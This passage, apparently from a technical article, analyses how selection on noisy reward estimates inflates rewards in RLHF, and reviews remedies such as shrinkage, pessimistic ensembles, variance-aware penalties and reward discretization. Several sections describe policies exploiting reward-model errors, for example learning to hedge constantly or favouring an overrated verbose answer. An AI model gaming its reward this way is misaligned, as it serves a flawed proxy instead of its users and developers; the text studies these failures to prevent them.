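*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In one of its examples, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. The effect is weaker when the true values are further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern remained.

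The overestimate grows with the number of options, from 22 points with ten grasps to 35 with a hundred and 46 with a thousand. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the same pattern in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

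A policy in training searches through many behaviours. The expert's errors are random, but once a reward model has been trained on the ratings, its error on any particular behaviour is fixed. The policy can therefore find a behaviour that the model overrates and repeat it.

### When shrinkage changes the choice

Shrinkage corrects the estimate by giving each rating a weight of 400/(400 + 400), or one half, since the reward and noise variances are equal. This reduces the winner's expected lead from 43.5 points to the correct 21.8. However, halving every grasp's lead doesn't change which grasp ranks first, so the noise model doesn't help a robot that only has to pick the best of these ten grasps.

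Shrinking the estimates can change which option the policy chooses if some estimates are less reliable than others. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving prompts through repeated trials, gives each option its own shrinkage factor, so the noisiest measurements shrink the most. It applies this to a series of winning prompts whose measured gains added up to 29.4 per cent, a figure it calls optimistically biased.

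The reward estimate for a behaviour also depends on the ratings of similar behaviours. Suppose the average grasp is worth 50, and the expert rates grasp D at 80 and grasp E at 75. Each has one close neighbour, and the rewards of a grasp and its neighbour have a correlation of 0.9. If D's neighbour is rated 40 and E's is rated 80, the estimates are 58 for D and 68 for E, so E ranks above D despite its lower rating.

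Uneven noise can also make a longer search harmful. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. As n grows, the predicted reward keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls. *Decision System Engineering* connects this known problem to the selection effect. Equal Gaussian noise can't cause the fall, since the winner's true reward in the grasp example keeps rising with the number of grasps. But suppose one answer in a hundred is unusual, and its noise has a standard deviation of 60 instead of 20. The table shows the winner's average true reward in this case, relative to the average answer.

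| Answers to choose from | Choosing the highest raw score | Choosing the highest shrunken score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 54 |

With 10,000 answers, the highest raw score almost always belongs to an unusual answer whose score is much too high by chance. Shrinkage multiplies the scores of unusual answers by 0.1 and those of ordinary ones by 0.5, so an ordinary answer then has the highest score.

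### Trusting the posterior mean

If the goal is to maximize average reward and the model is right, shrinkage is the only correction needed. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each behaviour's probability times its posterior mean reward μ(o), so the variance σ²(o) doesn't appear in it. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't change this, because the penalty depends on the policy and not on the reward.

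Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also recommends ranking options by posterior mean to correct for the selection effect. Daniel and colleagues' robot follows the same rule, since its policy learner receives only the posterior mean, μ(o).

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical support for using plain reward estimates. It studies policies trained on the best-fitting preference model with a KL penalty of strength τ and no adjustment for uncertainty. It proves guarantees of the same order as earlier ones for methods that adjust rewards down or up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy makes no answer more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as it was before training, so it can't put all its probability on one overrated answer.

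The protection weakens quickly as the KL weight τ falls. The factor exp(1/τ), which also appears in Wu and colleagues' bound on the losses during learning, grows from 2.7 when τ is 1 to about 22,000 when τ is 0.1. The proof also assumes that the true preference model is among the candidates, which may not hold for real neural networks.

### Lowering uncertain rewards

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model is wrong but predicts the results of past treatments with an average error as small as one likes. Because the line keeps rising, the model recommends the largest possible treatment, which achieves nothing. Choosing past treatments at random and testing the model on separate data don't prevent this. The straight-line model of grip force described earlier fails in the same way, because it always favours a firmer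 grip.

A cautious developer might therefore lower a reward wherever the model is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive an amount by imagining an adversary who can replace the model's distribution of the reward, p, with a worse one, Q, but pays for the change. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the adversary can achieve:

min over Q of { average reward under Q + τ KL(Q ‖ p) }

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary's best move is to shift the whole bell curve down by some distance δ. This costs τδ²/2σ², so the total is

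μ − δ + τδ²/2σ²

which is lowest when δ = σ²/τ. Substituting that value gives

pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/2τ

In the running example, the expert has rated grasp A at 80 and has never rated grasp B. With a τ of 50, A's reward falls from 76.9 to 73.1, but B's falls from 46.2 to −19.2. The last column of the table shows how often a policy would choose A if it started with an equal chance of either and trained with τ as the KL weight. Training multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

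| Reward used | Grasp A | Grasp B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, μ | 76.9 | 46.2 | 65% |
| Pessimistic, μ − σ²/2τ | 73.1 | −19.2 | 86% |
| Optimistic, μ + σ²/2τ | 80.8 | 111.5 | 35% |

The size of the penalty depends heavily on τ. When τ is 500, B's pessimistic reward is 39.6, close to B's mean reward. When τ is 10, it is −281, about four standard deviations below the mean.

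Hahami and colleagues use the same τ for the adversary and the policy "for simplicity" and acknowledge that the two weights have different roles. A developer could reasonably want a policy that moves freely and distrusts uncertain rewards only a little. The formula is a sensible default, but the derivation doesn't show that it applies the right amount of caution.

Pessimism also helps only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. A straight line fitted to thousands of ratings will have a small posterior variance even at a crushing grip, so subtracting that variance would hardly change the recommendation. Pessimism would do equally little to correct a bias that all the ratings share.

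### Three ways to combine an ensemble

Developers who train several reward models usually use the average prediction, the lowest prediction, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of the adversary's formula. If p gives equal weight to K predictions r₁ to r_K, the exact pessimistic reward is

−τ log( (e^(−r₁/τ) + … + e^(−r_K/τ)) / K )

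In their illustration, eight of ten reward models give a suspect answer a high reward, while two flag it. Suppose the eight predict 80 and the two predict 20.

| τ | Exact pessimistic reward | Average minus variance/2τ |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67.4 | 67.4 |
| 50 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| 10 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 28.0 | 4.0 |

As τ grows, both columns approach the average, 68. As τ shrinks, the exact reward approaches the lowest prediction, 20. The variance formula is exact for a bell curve, but these predictions form two separate clusters, and at a τ of 5 the formula gives a reward far below every member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because a few predictions aren't enough to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance.

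The lowest prediction depends on the size of the ensemble. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is typically 1.2 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of twenty is 1.9 below. Adding members therefore makes the policy more cautious even though the uncertainty is the same. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the lowest prediction worked worse than the average when the ensemble was too small or its members too similar. They explain the three rules but ran no experiments themselves, so they don't show which rule trains the best policy.

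### Raising uncertain rewards

A robot that always uses the pessimistic reward may never try grasp B, and so may never learn whether B is better than A. If an expert can rate new attempts, an optimistic reward may be the better choice.

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic reward. A policy trained on a known reward r weights each behaviour by exp(r/τ). If r is uncertain, one can average that weight over the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior, the average is exp(μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), the same weight as for a known reward of μ + σ²/(2τ). Uncertainty raises the average because exp(r/τ) rises more when r increases than it falls when r decreases by the same amount. In the running example, B's reward becomes 111.5 and A's 80.8, so the policy prefers B.

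This has been called the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward, but it is optimal only if we want to average exp(r/τ). An agent that wants the highest average reward should still use μ. The bonus makes sense as a way to gather information. If B turns out to be bad, the expert's rating lowers its estimate, and the robot has lost only an attempt or two. If nobody will rate the policy's new behaviour, nothing corrects the mistake, and the bonus just makes the policy prefer behaviour whose reward is most uncertain.

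Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study learning from feedback that keeps arriving. They add a bonus that grows with uncertainty and prove that total losses grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The method uses comparisons, but they show that it extends to noisy numerical ratings. In a simulation with ten possible actions, however, using the reward estimate alone was competitive. A policy with a KL penalty chooses partly at random, so it sometimes tries uncertain actions even without the bonus.

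Noise can create a similar upward shift by accident. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) trains a language model directly on ratings from 0 to 10, with no reward model and no noise term. For each prompt, the method computes a baseline from the sum of exp(rating/τ) over the available answers. With many answers, noise in the ratings would raise that baseline by about σ_n²/2τ. All answers to a prompt share this baseline, so their order wouldn't change, but their targets would all be too low.

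### Dividing by the variance

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty lowers the reward for uncertain answers whether the evidence about them is favorable or unfavorable. Another approach is to change the policy less where the reward is uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) does this by multiplying the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward, σ². In the paper's theory, the best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/(βσ²)), where β sets the overall strength of the penalty.

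The measure of success here is risk, the probability that training leaves the policy no better than it was at the start. In a simulation with three options, the worst option had a very uncertain estimate, and the starting policy chose each option a third of the time. Training on the estimates alone carried a 39 per cent risk, and taking their variance into account reduced it to 0.15 per cent. The second figure can't be a simple count, since the simulation drew only 1,000 sets of estimates and 0.15 per cent of 1,000 is 1.5. The uneven noise in this example also favours the method that uses the variance.

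They then trained real language models, 80 times with ordinary PPO and 80 times with the variance-aware version. With GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models, the variance-aware version reduced the risk from 29 to 5 per cent. With Mistral-7B and rewards from Gemini 1.5 Flash, it reduced the risk only from 48 to 41 per cent. Average true reward did not differ significantly between the two methods in any test, so the benefit was fewer bad training runs.

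The Mistral test, like most of the others, used artificial noise. A language model gave each answer an interval of scores, and training used a random score from that interval. Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the interval's midpoint, so the errors averaged to zero.

Some of the benefit may also have come from a stronger penalty. In the published algorithm, ordinary PPO has a penalty weight of 1 and the variance-aware version has a weight of σ². A score interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the penalty would be 33 times as strong. A fairer comparison would also have included ordinary PPO with a stronger penalty.

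Another test did vary how uneven the noise was. When the score range narrowed from 1–100 to 1–10, the noise became more even across answers. The variance in results between runs was 4.5 times as high for ordinary PPO as for the variance-aware version with the wider range, and 1.8 times as high with the narrower one. This fits the earlier argument that modelling noise changes a choice mainly when the noise is uneven.

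Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a paper they have since revised, develop a version called RAPO (Risk-Aware Policy Optimization). It gives each answer to a prompt the score

(reward − c) / σ²

where c is the average reward for that prompt, with more weight on the more certain answers. Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 60, 50 and 90, with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 40. Then c is 56, and the scores are 0.039, −0.061 and 0.021. The answer with a reward of 90 gets a smaller boost than the one with 60. By comparison, the pessimistic rewards with a τ of 50 would be 59, 49 and 74, so the uncertain answer would still come first.

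They prove that, for Gaussian errors and small enough steps, no measure of distance from the starting policy in a broad class gives a lower risk than one based on the errors' variances and correlations. RAPO only approximates this measure, because exact versions are impractical for long answers. The table shows the risk after PPO training, using twenty reward models to estimate the variance and a separate one as the truth.

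| Language model and permitted change | Ordinary PPO | Reward minus 0.1 × variance | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, smallest | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, largest | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, smallest | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

Subtracting a small multiple of the variance made almost no difference for either model, but a larger multiple could do harm. In simulations with 50 options, subtracting the full variance raised the risk from 16 to 29 per cent, probably because it moved the policy away from good but uncertain options.

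These risk figures don't show how large the improvements were, though. A policy that improved by a tiny amount every time would have a risk of zero.

RAPO could also treat a nearly certain comparison as a doubtful one, because it uses each answer's own variance and ignores the correlations between answers' scores. When ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data scored the preferred answers to reasoning questions, their scores had an average variance of 4.7, on a scale of 1 to 20. But the variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores was only 0.09, so the models' scores differed mostly in their general level.

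### Weighting answers by reliability

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. One of four answers is brief and useful, and it gets a reward of 8.0. Another is long, repetitive and full of bold text, but the reward model mistakenly gives it 20.0. The group mean is 9.0, so the useful answer has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one has +1.66.

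Their method, uncertainty-aware reward modelling (UARM), is the one that predicts quantiles of the ratings and uses the median as the reward. It turns the width of each answer's prediction interval into a noise variance σᵢ². Subtracting the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards leaves an estimate of the real variation between answers, σ_s². The new advantage is

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σᵢ²) × (reward − group mean) / σ_s

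The first factor, the reliability weight, has the same form as the weight on a single noisy rating. It is near 1 for a narrow interval and near 0 for a very wide one.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the long answer and 2 for the other three. The group's rewards have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is 28, so σ_s² is about 16. The long answer's weight is 0.14, which cuts its advantage from 1.66 to 0.38. But the useful answer still has a negative advantage of −0.20, because UARM keeps the ordinary group mean, which the faulty reward of 20.0 still inflates. A mean weighted by reliability would be about 6.1, which is below the useful answer's reward.

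If every answer is equally noisy, the weight is the same for all of them, and UARM only changes the size of the update.

The interval width is also probably the wrong measure for a policy, which needs an estimate of how far off the predicted median might be. Pan and colleagues adjust the intervals to contain about 90 per cent of the ratings in a held-out part of the training data, so the width describes how much ratings vary. That variation can be large where the possible error in the median is small, or the reverse, as in the earlier example of jokes and legal contracts.

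The conversion to a variance also seems to be wrong. It divides the interval's full width by the number of standard deviations on one side, which for a normal distribution gives twice the standard deviation and so four times the variance.

Pan and colleagues tested how well UARM predicts ratings on the half of each test set where it was most confident. UARM explained 54, 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in ratings on three datasets, compared with 53, 77 and 96 per cent for the best competing methods. But predictions will be closer to the ratings wherever the ratings themselves vary little, so this test can't distinguish cases where UARM knows the median rating precisely from cases where the ratings have little noise. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward model) and improves alignment, but the experiments test only reward prediction, and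 the paper leaves broader tests of policy training to future work.

### Rounding off small differences

GRPO also magnifies small errors when all the answers are about equally good. If a group has two answers with rewards of 8.0 and 8.2, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as they would be with rewards of 0 and 20. Shrinking both rewards by the same factor doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor.

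Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found that reward models can give equally good answers very different scores. If a question asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct. The Skywork V1 reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, which is lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who did not win. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that such errors depend on the content of the answer and so aren't random to the policy, which can learn to exploit them.

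Their remedy is to give answers the same reward unless the difference between their estimated rewards is convincing. They run the reward model on each answer four times with random parts of the network switched off, which gives a rough standard deviation for its reward. They use this to calculate the probability that two answers' true rewards are within a chosen distance of each other. They then group answers that are probably that close and give each group a whole-number reward according to its rank.

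In a controlled test, a reward model learned from comparisons of which 80 per cent favoured following instructions correctly and 20 per cent favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw rewards learned to hedge constantly and became worse at the task. A policy trained on grouped rewards hedged less and kept its accuracy.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models, two KL weights and three benchmarks, making 24 comparisons. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them and never worse by more than that. This is a lenient threshold with only three training runs per setting. In one setting, a failed run pulled the average score on a mathematics test from 51.6 down to 33.4, but this still did not count as worse because the runs varied so much. Some of the largest gains came where training on raw rewards had gone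 badly. With the ArmoRM reward model and the higher KL weight, the mathematics score was 20.8 with raw rewards and 45.1 with grouped ones, both below the model's score of 47.2 before this training.

Grouping can also hide real differences between answers. On a benchmark with several correct answers per question, the GRM reward model scored a good answer clearly above a bad one 97 per cent of the time without grouping and 83 per cent with it. However, grouping increased how often equally good answers were treated as equal, from 41 to 79 per cent.

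Simply averaging the four runs, as in an ensemble, did no better on that balance than the raw rewards for any of the four reward models. An average still gives each answer a precise score, so the policy can still optimize for small differences in score between equally good answers.
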